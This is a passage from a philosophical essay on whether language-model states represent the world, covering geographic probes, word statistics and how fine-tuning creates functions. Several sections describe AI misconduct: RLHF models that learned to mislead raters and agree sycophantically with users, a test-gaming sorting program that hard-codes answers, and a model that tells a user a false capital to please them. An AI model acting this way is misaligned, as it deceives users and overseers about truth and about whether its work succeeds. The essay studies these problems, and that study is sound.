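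Adding one fixed step can give the right answer for many countries only if their capitals lie in roughly the same direction from them, so the model's output depends on a relation between points. Williams also supposes, though he admits this is speculative, that the model works out the step by comparing France with Paris and then applies it to Poland. He stresses that a result about one relation doesn't carry over to others. For example, a model could respond to the step from country to capital and ignore the distances between colours.

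### What attention can compare

According to Mallory, the attention heads in language models could make such comparisons. To set how much one token takes from another, an attention head calculates the dot product of two lists of numbers, one for each token, by multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results. The dot product of (2, 1) and (3, 4) is 10, and that of (2, 1) and (−3, 4) is −2. The result depends on how the two lists are related, and it affects all the computation that follows. Mallory contrasts this with older recurrent networks, which compress the text so far into a single list and have no operation that compares one word's list with another's.

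Attention lets a model use a relation, but only between tokens in the text. If a question asks whether Lyon is closer to Turin or to Oslo, an attention head could compare all three cities. If the text mentions only Lyon, the model may still use Lyon's position, but it would do so without relating it to another city's, as a honeybee uses a single dance without relating it to other dances.

Mallory's dispute with Maley, who responded to him in a 2026 paper, makes a practical difference here. For Maley, it would be enough that the activations vary in step with places. Mallory would still require an operation on the relations between the activations, however many dimensions they can vary along.

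Mallory had defined both kinds of representation by a one-to-one mapping, but he now concedes Maley's smaller point that two vehicles can share a content. Shea's definition already allows this, which is necessary for language models because "Holland" and "the Netherlands" may produce different activations for the same country.

### Pushing cities around the map

Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) tested in *More than Correlation* whether a better map makes a model more successful. They trained probes to read latitude and longitude off the activations of GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion weights. Then they adjusted the activations for a city to move the probe's reading towards or away from the city's true coordinates, using the same gradient method that Li and colleagues used on Othello-GPT. The model had to complete a sentence saying which country the city is in.

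After 80 steps towards the true coordinates, the share of correct answers rose by only 0.18 percentage points, whereas after 80 steps away from them it fell almost to zero. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model was already doing about as well as it could, so a more accurate position helped little.

The two changes may also have differed greatly in size. Suppose that the probe is linear, the loss is the squared error, and each step changes the error by 5 per cent. If the reading starts 4 degrees off, 80 steps towards the truth reduce the error to 4 × 0.95⁸⁰, or about 0.07 degrees, while 80 steps away from the truth increase it to 4 × 1.05⁸⁰, or about 198 degrees. That is more than the 180 degrees of latitude between the poles. A change that large might damage the activations in ways unrelated to geography. Chen and colleagues also used a loss based on distance over the earth's surface.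 That distance has a maximum, so the problem may be less severe with that loss.

In a more specific test, Chen and colleagues pushed the model's representation of one city towards the location of another. They trained a separate classifier to identify a city's country from the model's last layer. When they pushed Tokyo towards the coordinates of Buenos Aires, the classifier's scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell, though not by enough to change its answer. In a related test with this classifier, random changes to the activations did not affect accuracy.

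This is better evidence that the directions the probe found matter to later processing. But the answer in all of these tests is a country, and features for countries or regions could supply that without a map. A push towards Buenos Aires might work by strengthening a feature for South America. Each test also moves only one city at a time, so at most it shows that the model uses a city's position, not that it uses the distance between two cities.

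Williams has two further reservations. Chen and colleagues counted an answer as a success if it was true, but GPT-Neo had only been pretrained, and pretraining rewards probable words rather than true ones. They also strengthened and weakened only the match with real geography, and the model might have been using a different match that changed along with it.

### A map made of words

The most plausible alternative is that the model's activations match the statistics of words. People who write about Lyon often mention Grenoble and seldom Lagos. A model that encoded only which names occur together would tend to put Lyon near Grenoble and far from Lagos. Its activations would then resemble a map of the world because the statistics do.

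*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) explains how this can happen. It starts from the finding that how often two place names occur together depends mostly on the distance between the places. It proves that training on such statistics arranges the names in a curved sheet, like a map, in simple models that assign a list of numbers to each word. Words for historical dates form a curved line for the same reason. The predictions also hold for a range of larger models.

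The colour results fit this explanation too. Abdou and colleagues tested fastText, whose word vectors are fixed lists of numbers that summarize which words occur together. Its τ was 0.23, almost the same as BERT's 0.24. BERT scored only slightly higher, 0.76 to 0.72, on a second measure that used a linear mapping from activations to colours.

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, made the same comparison for Gurnee and Tegmark's places and historical figures. He represented each name by the average of the vectors for its words and trained the same kind of probe.

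| | R² for coordinates of places | R² for year of death |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, largest model | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Llama-2, smallest model | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Averaged word vectors | 0.50 to 0.59 | 0.42 to 0.57 |

The language models do considerably better, but Barenholtz finds that most of their advantage comes from putting places in the right country and people in the right century. Within a country or century, all the methods order places and people poorly. Part of the advantage also comes from identifying which place or person a name refers to. His vectors for individual Wikipedia articles, which avoid ambiguous names, matched the smallest Llama-2 model on year of death and a Pythia model on coordinates.

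*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) also re-examines Gurnee and Tegmark's scores, measuring how much of the possible improvement over simple cues the probes achieve. For New York City, the scores are too low to distinguish a map of the city from clues in the wording of the place names. The evidence is stronger for the dates of songs, films and books, where the probes achieve at least three quarters of the possible improvement.

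So language models may rely on a map or on word statistics, and we can't tell which by reading coordinates off the activations. Gurnee and Tegmark have some evidence of a different kind for dates. In the smallest Llama-2 model, they fixed the activation of a single neuron while the model completed sentences about when a famous song, film or book was written. Changing the fixed value changed the decade the model predicted. But a neuron that tracks the vocabulary of a period might have the same effect.

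On Shea's theory, states inside a language model could represent geography even if the model's task is to predict text. A match with the statistics of text explains success at that task directly, while a match with geography explains it only if we add that people tend to mention nearby places together. This seems to favour word statistics as the content of the model's output, but states in the middle of the process can have other contents. Othello-GPT also learned only to predict tokens, and the best explanation of how it does so includes the state of the squares. Similarly, a language model might compute where something is as a step towards predicting what a writer will say about it.

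### Canberra or Sydney

Williams proposes an experiment to distinguish between the two explanations, which would run on a real model the test that Shea imagined for the robot's sensor. It works only where the facts differ from what the word statistics suggest. Australia is probably such a case, since its capital is Canberra but texts are likely to mention Australia together with Sydney more often. The same is probably true of Nigeria, whose capital is Abuja, and Lagos.

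The experimenter would pick a layer and adjust its activations in one of two ways. The first adjustment makes the step from each country lead more exactly to its capital, so the step from Australia leads to Canberra. The second makes it lead more exactly to the city that texts most often mention with the country, so the step from Australia leads to Sydney. For a model that has been through pretraining only, success means giving a high probability to the words that actually come next, across many kinds of text. The results might look like this, with invented figures:

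| Change to the layer | Average probability of the actual next word |
|---|---|
| None | 0.50 |
| Closer match with capitals | 0.56 |
| Closer match with word statistics | 0.52 |
| Looser match with capitals | 0.40 |
| Looser match with word statistics | 0.48 |

These figures would suggest that the layer uses a correspondence with real countries and their capitals. If the effects of the two adjustments were swapped, the figures would instead suggest that it uses a correspondence with word statistics.

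The result would depend on which statistics the experimenter chose. Even if "Sydney" appears near "Australia" more often than "Canberra" does, most texts that begin "The capital of Australia is" presumably continue with "Canberra". A model that tracked what follows that whole phrase would give the correct answer without representing the fact. So the experiment could rule out reliance on simple co-occurrence. But richer statistics match the facts more closely, which makes it harder to adjust the match to the facts without also adjusting the match to the statistics.

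The two should still differ where writers are often wrong. Williams imagines a text in the style of someone who knows little geography. A model might start from the true capital and then shift away from it to predict the writer's mistake, in which case a closer match with the real capitals could help the model predict a false sentence.

### Experiments that come close

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 carry out parts of this experiment, but none adjusts both matches and compares the effects. Millière and Buckner regard Othello-GPT as a good example of a model that uses a structural correspondence, but they call it "more controversial" whether ordinary language models use correspondences with the real world.

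*Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) comes closest to testing relations between positions. It identifies three directions in a model's activations that seem to encode where objects are, moves the objects along them, and checks whether the model's answers about spatial relations change to match. They did in 446 of 600 cases. The method worked every time for "above", "below" and "left", but in 79 of 100 cases for "right", 62 for "in front" and only 5 for "behind", so the model does not seem to use all three dimensions equally well.

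In *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026), removing features that seemed to encode spatial information lowered accuracy by 29 per cent on orientation tasks and by 14.5 per cent on tasks that required the model to carry out a spatial program. Removing other features had a negligible effect. Both studies show that the models use something spatial, but neither compares it with word statistics.

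Evidence about distances between real places is more limited. *Exploring Geographic Relative Space in Large Language Models through Activation Patching* (2026) reports preliminary results for 249 place names, obtained by swapping activations between prompts that say "near" a place and prompts that give a distance in miles. Disturbing the number seems to have the clearest effects, while disturbing the words "miles from" has weaker effects, spread more widely across the network.

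*From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) tests how the format in which a model receives locations affects its descriptions of places in Los Angeles and London, including places in regions left out of its training. Models given coordinates as text were good at recalling what they had learned about places in their training data, but models given locations in a continuous form, in which nearby places get similar numbers, were better at describing the regions left out. A spatial arrangement therefore helps a model with unfamiliar places. In this study, however, the researchers supplied the arrangement, and the models given text coordinates relied more on remembered associations.

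## What ratings and checked answers add to next-word training

Language models that become chatbots are fine-tuned after pretraining, and the two stages reward different things. On Shea's theory, a new kind of feedback can stabilize a new outcome, so fine-tuning may give a network a task it did not have before.

### If Poland moved its capital

Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków. Few people hear about it at first, so most keep writing "Warsaw". A language model that finished its training before the move also completes "the capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw".

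Whether this is a mistake depends on the model's task. Suppose nine out of ten people who write the phrase after the move continue it with "Warsaw" and one with "Kraków". A model that gives "Warsaw" a probability of 0.9 and "Kraków" 0.1 has an average loss of about 0.33 on their texts. Reversing the two probabilities would raise the average loss to 2.08. So if training stabilized the prediction of probable text, "Warsaw" is a success.

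If training stabilized true answers, "Warsaw" is a failure. The model then misrepresents where something is even though no part of it has broken, like Shea's robot after someone has moved the charger overnight.

A model can answer successfully even when one of its internal states is wrong. Suppose a pretrained model predicts what people will write by using a state that represents a country's actual capital. If the country moves its capital but people mostly keep writing the old name, that state will misrepresent the capital and still lead to the most probable word. The task therefore determines which answers count as successful, but it doesn't by itself determine what each internal state represents.

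### Whether predicting words concerns anything else

In 2021 the philosopher Patrick Butlin doubted that next-word prediction could give a model any function directed at the world. The task concerns only how probable some words are, given others. Grindrod (2024) reports in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* that Butlin has since changed his view, but thinks the original doubt was right about internal states. A model trained on a sophisticated artificial language whose expressions refer to nothing would probably learn to predict that language well, though its states would have nothing outside the language to be about.

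This shows that good prediction doesn't guarantee content about the world, but training on ordinary text could still produce such content. Much of what people write, unlike the artificial language, depends on how the world is. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that representing the world could therefore be an efficient way to predict words. For example, a model would continue a physics textbook better if some of its states tracked the physics. Training would then favour those states, even though nobody had set out to reward them.

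Prediction can depend on something unseen. For example, a machine might have two settings, A and B. On setting A it prints A nine times out of ten and otherwise B, and on setting B it does the reverse. Someone picks a setting at random and leaves it there, and the machine prints A, A, B. The probability that it is on setting A is now 0.081 / (0.081 + 0.009), or 0.9, so the best prediction gives A a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82, for the next letter. A good way to arrive at 0.82 is to work out how likely each setting is.

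Goldstein and Levinstein cite a 2024 experiment by Shai and colleagues, who trained language-model networks on symbols from more complicated hidden processes of this kind. The activations came to encode the probability of each hidden state, in the geometric arrangement implied by the mathematics of ideal prediction. They also carried information about symbols beyond the next one.

These results count against Butlin's original argument, since the networks learned only to predict symbols and still came to track their source. But a hidden state in a small artificial process is much easier to infer from its output than a country's capital is from what people write. Whether an ordinary pretrained model relies on facts about capitals or on the habits of writers is an empirical question that experiments on the maps inside such models have not settled.

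Millière and Buckner warn against what they call the redescription fallacy, which is inferring from the fact that pretraining rewarded only token prediction that a model can do nothing else. They find two mistakes in this inference: treating the objective that shaped a system as a complete description of what the system does, and forgetting that most models are trained further with different objectives.

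### Coelho Mollo and Millière's two conditions

This further training is the basis of the main argument in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. In the version published in February 2026, Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that a model's internal state refers to something in the world if it meets two conditions:

- it stands in an appropriate causal and informational relation to that thing;
- it has a history of selection that has given it the function of carrying this information.

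To meet the informational condition, they appeal to the human origin of text. Cities affect the people who see them, those people write about the cities, and the writing affects the model. People also depend on such long chains when they learn about quarks or ancient cities. A text-only model differs from a person in that all its links to the world pass through someone else's words.

The selection condition is harder to meet, and Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on fine-tuning to argue that models can meet it. Companies fine-tune chatbots to meet norms such as factual accuracy, which depends on how the world is. Suppose one of a model's states carries information about which city is Poland's capital, and this helps the model answer correctly. If fine-tuning preserves the state for that reason, the state acquires the function of carrying that information.

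In Dretske's account of learning, reward puts an existing inner state to use. Fine-tuning fits this account better than pretraining does, because a pretrained model may already have states that correlate with capital cities before anyone rewards it for naming them correctly.

Grindrod finds it odd that a procedure as minor as fine-tuning could determine whether a model's states have content. Pretraining accounts for most of what makes language models impressive, and GPT-3, released in 2020, performed very well on many tests before any fine-tuning. Grindrod concludes that one should ask about the meaning of a model's words instead of the content of its states. A model's words can have meaning because it uses a language that people already share, much as someone can use a person's name without having met them.

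On Shea's theory, however, the amount of training doesn't matter. A single episode of learning can create a function, and a small change in the weights can make a state guide behaviour in a new way. Grindrod's premise has also become less plausible, since fine-tuning, as Coelho Mollo and Millière observe, is increasingly central to what models can do. But Grindrod is right that fine-tuning can't explain every useful state. If a state doesn't affect whether answers score well, fine-tuning may leave it in place, as evolution does with many harmless traits.

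### What the two conditions leave out

Coelho Mollo and Millière attach functions to internal states, which training selects for the information they carry. Shea attaches functions to outcomes, then has to identify the correlations that directly explain those outcomes. This extra step matters in the Poland example because a state that correlates with the country's actual capital also correlates with the city that most texts name as its capital. If we say that training selected the state for carrying information, we still have to say which information.

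Coelho Mollo and Millière's conditions also lack Shea's requirement of robustness. Suppose engineers fine-tune a model on a single question, "What is the capital of Poland?", until it always answers "Warsaw", but it gives no sensible answer to any other wording. One of its states might carry information about Poland's capital, and training might have kept the state for that reason. Under their conditions, the state would then refer to the capital. On Shea's theory, this training would not give the state content, because one question with one fixed answer is too narrow a range of inputs for a task function.

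Real chatbots differ from this model because they answer the question in many wordings and languages. But they aren't equally robust in everything they do. Millière and Buckner report that models that can solve advanced mathematical problems can still fail on variations of the question of whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers. Goldstein and Levinstein regard this sensitivity to wording as perhaps the most serious objection to saying that models have beliefs and desires. For Shea's theory, it implies only that a model may have the task of naming capitals correctly and lack the task of comparing weights correctly, even if the same fine-tuning rewarded both.

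### How ratings reach the language model

Human ratings usually change a model in the following steps:

1. The language model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person chooses the better one.
2. Engineers collect many such choices and train a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a score that predicts them.
3. The language model writes new answers, and the reward model scores them in place of a person.
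4. A training algorithm adjusts the language model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable.

The usual formula for the reward model turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the probability that the person chose A is 0.73. If the person chose A, the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If the person chose B, the loss is 1.31, and training will bring the scores closer together or reverse their order.

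Now suppose that a company collects ratings after Poland's capital has moved. The language model answers "Kraków" with probability 0.3 and "Warsaw" with probability 0.7, and a single adjustable number z determines the choice, so that the probability p of "Kraków" is 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The average score rises or falls with z at a rate of

p(1 − p) × (score of "Kraków" − score of "Warsaw").

If the raters have heard about the move, "Kraków" might score 1 and "Warsaw" 0. The rate is then 0.21, and one step with a learning rate of 1 raises the probability of "Kraków" from 0.30 to about 0.35. If the raters haven't heard about it, the scores are reversed and the same step lowers the probability to about 0.26. The weights move in opposite directions in the two cases, even though the facts about Poland are the same.

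### Approval and truth

Williams holds that this kind of training selects against false answers because they are false, whereas pretraining penalizes a false continuation only if it is also improbable. This is plausible when raters check the facts and get them right. But in the example, how the weights change depends on what the raters believe.

Training on ratings makes winning approval a function of the model's answers, just as a child's clapping in Shea's example acquires the function of making a parent smile. Giving true answers can also become a function, but only where answers regularly win approval because they are true. A similar problem arose with the image classifier when its labellers consistently mistook huskies for wolves.

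Sharma and colleagues (2023) found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* that both people and reward models sometimes prefer a convincingly written answer that agrees with the user to a correct one. A model can therefore raise its score by working out what the user thinks and agreeing with it.

Wen and colleagues (2024) tested how ratings affect a model in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). They gave people between 3 and 10 minutes to judge whether a model's answers to reading questions, or its computer programs, were correct. Fine-tuning on human feedback made the model's output more convincing to these people, but did not improve its performance on the tasks. Their rate of accepting wrong answers rose by 24.1 per cent for the reading questions and 18.3 per cent for the programs.

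On these tasks, training increased raters' approval without making the answers true more often, so it is hard to argue that truth was the outcome it stabilized. This result doesn't apply to every question, since a rater can look up a capital in a few seconds but may not find an error in a long program in ten minutes. On Shea's theory, the same chatbot could have the task of giving true answers about capitals but only convincing answers about programs.

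A model trained to win approval may still represent facts. Suppose a user believes Istanbul is the capital of Turkey. To agree with this user and also satisfy better-informed ones, a model could track both the actual capital and what each user thinks it is. It would then answer "Istanbul" in one conversation and "Ankara" in another. Its representation of the actual capital would be correct in both conversations, although only the second answer would be true.

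### Answers that a program can check

In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check answers without human ratings. Suppose a model writes 16 solutions to a problem and 4 of them pass the check. In one common scheme, a solution that passes gets a score of 1, one that fails gets 0, and the algorithm subtracts the average, 0.25, from each score. Each success then counts for +0.75 and each failure for −0.25. Training makes the successful solutions more probable and the others less probable.

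When answers are checked, a confident tone does not increase the reward, but training stabilizes passing the check, and a check can have gaps. Suppose a model has to write a program that sorts lists, and the checker tries it on only three lists. A program that stores the three sorted lists and prints the matching one will pass. If training regularly rewarded such programs, the model's task would be to pass the tests, and a program that failed on a fourth list would not count as a failure at that task. If the tests covered many unpredictable lists, programs would much less often pass without sorting correctly. A wrong answer is even less likely to pass a proof checker, because it examines every step of a formal proof.

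Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and training that checks only the final answer may reward the whole text when that answer is correct. Millière and Buckner report evidence that the validity of this reasoning can be surprisingly unrelated to whether the answer is right. Models have even done better after training on invalid or nonsensical reasoning. If so, producing right answers is a task function of such a model, but producing valid written steps may not be. A sentence in the reasoning could then be false in English without reflecting a mistaken internal state.

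Mathematics also raises a difficulty for Coelho Mollo and Millière's informational condition, since numbers don't cause anything. Shea's definition of correlation uses probabilities instead of causes, but a single mathematical truth has a probability of 1 whatever the model's state. Considering many problems together avoids this difficulty. If half of the problems in a set have even answers, but the probability of an even answer is 90 per cent when the model is in a certain state, that state carries information about the answer. Programs are a simpler case because what happens when a computer runs one is an ordinary physical event.

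### Recordings, robots and the results of action

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that cameras and limbs are neither necessary nor sufficient to connect a model with the world. In one version of their paper, they imagine an implant that records everything a person sees, hears and does over a lifetime. Engineers then train a network on recordings from millions of people to predict the next few seconds.

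This network would have far more information about the world than a language model has, but its training would compare predictions with recordings, just as pretraining compares predictions with text. If Butlin's original argument were sound, it would also apply here, and the network's task would concern only recordings. But if prediction can select for states that track the source of a recording, it can presumably do the same for text, though text provides less information.

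Adding a robot's body to an existing language model doesn't change much either if the model merely translates a person's request into commands for a separate controller, because its states have the same history as before. Coelho Mollo and Millière contrast this with newer robot models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics and the π series from the company Physical Intelligence. These are trained on images and language combined with information about the robot's posture and movements. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that at least some of these models' states persist because they help the robot choose actions that have the right effect on the world.

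The argument is stronger for training on the results of movements than for training on records of them. Suppose a person demonstrates how to pick up a bag, but a badly adjusted camera records every position 2 centimetres too far to the left. A robot that learns only to match the record will reach 2 centimetres to the left of the bag, and its loss will be low. A robot that gets a score for lifting the bag will learn to correct the error. Training has then directly stabilized the outcome of lifting bags, and the bag's real position helps explain the robot's success.

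Such a robot can also meet Shea's requirement of robustness in the most familiar way. If someone moves the bag while the arm is reaching, the camera shows the new position and the robot can adjust. A chatbot that has finished its training would have no similar way to detect that Poland had moved its capital, unless somebody mentioned it in the prompt or the chatbot could search for news.

### What a model can learn within a prompt

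Language models can also pick up tasks from a few examples in a prompt, without any change to their weights. Goldstein and Levinstein describe giving a model the nationalities of Einstein and Gandhi and then asking for Marie Curie's. Models often do better with such examples than without them. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a task given in a prompt can come with a standard of success that concerns the world and not just the text.

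A task function is harder to find here on Shea's definition. The person who wrote the prompt supplied the examples, so they aren't past outputs of the model that feedback has reinforced. Shea's objection to Millikan also applies to the suggestion that earlier training stabilized a general ability to continue patterns, and that each new task inherits its function from this ability. A general-purpose ability doesn't determine which of several patterns is the right one.

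Suppose a prompt labels Lima and Quito 1 and Oslo and Rome 0, then asks about Bogotá. Lima and Quito are in South America and south of the equator, whereas Bogotá is in South America but north of the equator. If the model answers 1, it is right about the continent and wrong about the hemisphere. If the user had one of these in mind, that intention would settle which answer is correct, but nothing in the model's training or the four examples does.

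But if the user replies that 1 was wrong, the model has received feedback on its output, and the correction stays in the conversation and affects later answers. A frozen image classifier can't learn this way, because it keeps nothing from one picture to the next. Shea's definition requires that learning contributed to a disposition, but it doesn't require a change in weights. On a generous reading, then, a conversation could create a function that lasts until the conversation ends. Goldstein and Levinstein also count such changes as a temporary form of learning, and point out that people forget things too.

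But the new disposition belongs to the network together with the text of the conversation. Without that text, a network with the same weights would label Bogotá as it did before. So if anything has acquired a function, it is the combination of network and text.

### Tasks that come from users

Alternatively, present use could determine the task, whatever happened in training. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) proposes that a system has a "deployment function" to do whatever people design, deploy or use it to do. On this view, a chatbot that people use to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if it has only been through pretraining. If Poland moves its capital, the chatbot then fails at that function when it answers "Warsaw".

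On this proposal, a part's function is whatever it does that contributes to the purpose of the whole, so engineers' intentions can give functions to a network's internal parts even though the engineers seldom know what those parts do. Ancient Roman concrete, for example, resists seawater because some of its minerals form plate-like structures. The builders knew nothing about these structures, but they wanted concrete that would last in the sea, so on this account forming the structures was a function of the minerals.

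The proposal suits researchers who want to know why a chatbot fails at the job people now give it. Shea also allows intentions to create task functions, so he could accept many of its conclusions. However, the content it assigns varies with the user. "Warsaw" is a mistake for a traveller who wants to know where Poland's government sits, but a success for a sociologist who uses the same model to estimate what most people write, so the same activations could have different contents for the two of them. Like any appeal to design, the account also can't explain how content first arises, though it might still be right about machines.

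### Systems of several models and tools

Many current systems combine language models with search engines, stores of notes and programs that run code. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the content in such a system belongs to the original language model, a part that makes plans, or the whole system as it operates over time. They suggest that a theory may have to let different parts acquire content through different histories.

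The choice of system matters because Shea's definition requires the same system to have both a robust outcome and a suitable history or designer. In a system for repairing software, one model might make a plan, another write the code and a separate program run the tests. If a test fails, the planner tries something else, so the whole system repairs software robustly, although the planner alone repairs nothing. But if engineers trained the two models separately and connected them later, feedback has shaped the models and not the whole system. Repairing software is then a task function of the whole system only because the engineers intended it.

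The engineers could instead train the planner on whether the complete system succeeds. Past repairs would then help explain why the whole system is disposed to repair software, so software repair would be both robust and stabilized. However, Goldstein and Levinstein note that a user's prompt usually sets such a system's goal and that each session usually begins without memory of earlier ones. Training could give the system the general function of doing what users ask, while the particular goal would come from the user.

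Assigning contents to the parts of the system separately can also be useful. Suppose the test program finds no tests to run and reports zero failures. That count is correct. But if the planner has learned to treat zero failures as a sign that the code works, its own state may represent the code as working when it doesn't. The mistake begins when the test program passes its count to the planner, and we would miss this if we assigned a single content to the whole system.

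### Contents that match no human concept

The candidates for content discussed so far have English names, such as *the capital of Poland* or *a program that works*. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that some of a network's contents may be partly or wholly "alien". A network might track features that matter for the predictions and scores it is trained on but don't correspond to any category people use, even though people wrote the training text.

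An alien content could be quite precise, unlike the frog's "flyish", which is imprecise because several ordinary descriptions fit it equally well. Suppose a reward model's score depends on a fixed combination of an answer's accuracy, politeness and length, and one state in the language model tracks exactly this combination. *Helpful* would then be only a rough translation of the state's content.

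Shea restricts his test to natural properties to exclude poor candidates for a causal explanation, so the restriction need not rule out the combination of the three qualities. If the reward model calculates that combination, then the combination helped cause the scores that shaped the language model, which makes it a better candidate for this network than any of the three qualities alone.

Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a good theory of content for networks should help predict the effects of interventions. To test the proposed content, a researcher could strengthen the state and see whether the answers become more accurate, more polite and longer in the expected proportions. If only their politeness changed, the ordinary English word "polite" would describe the state better.
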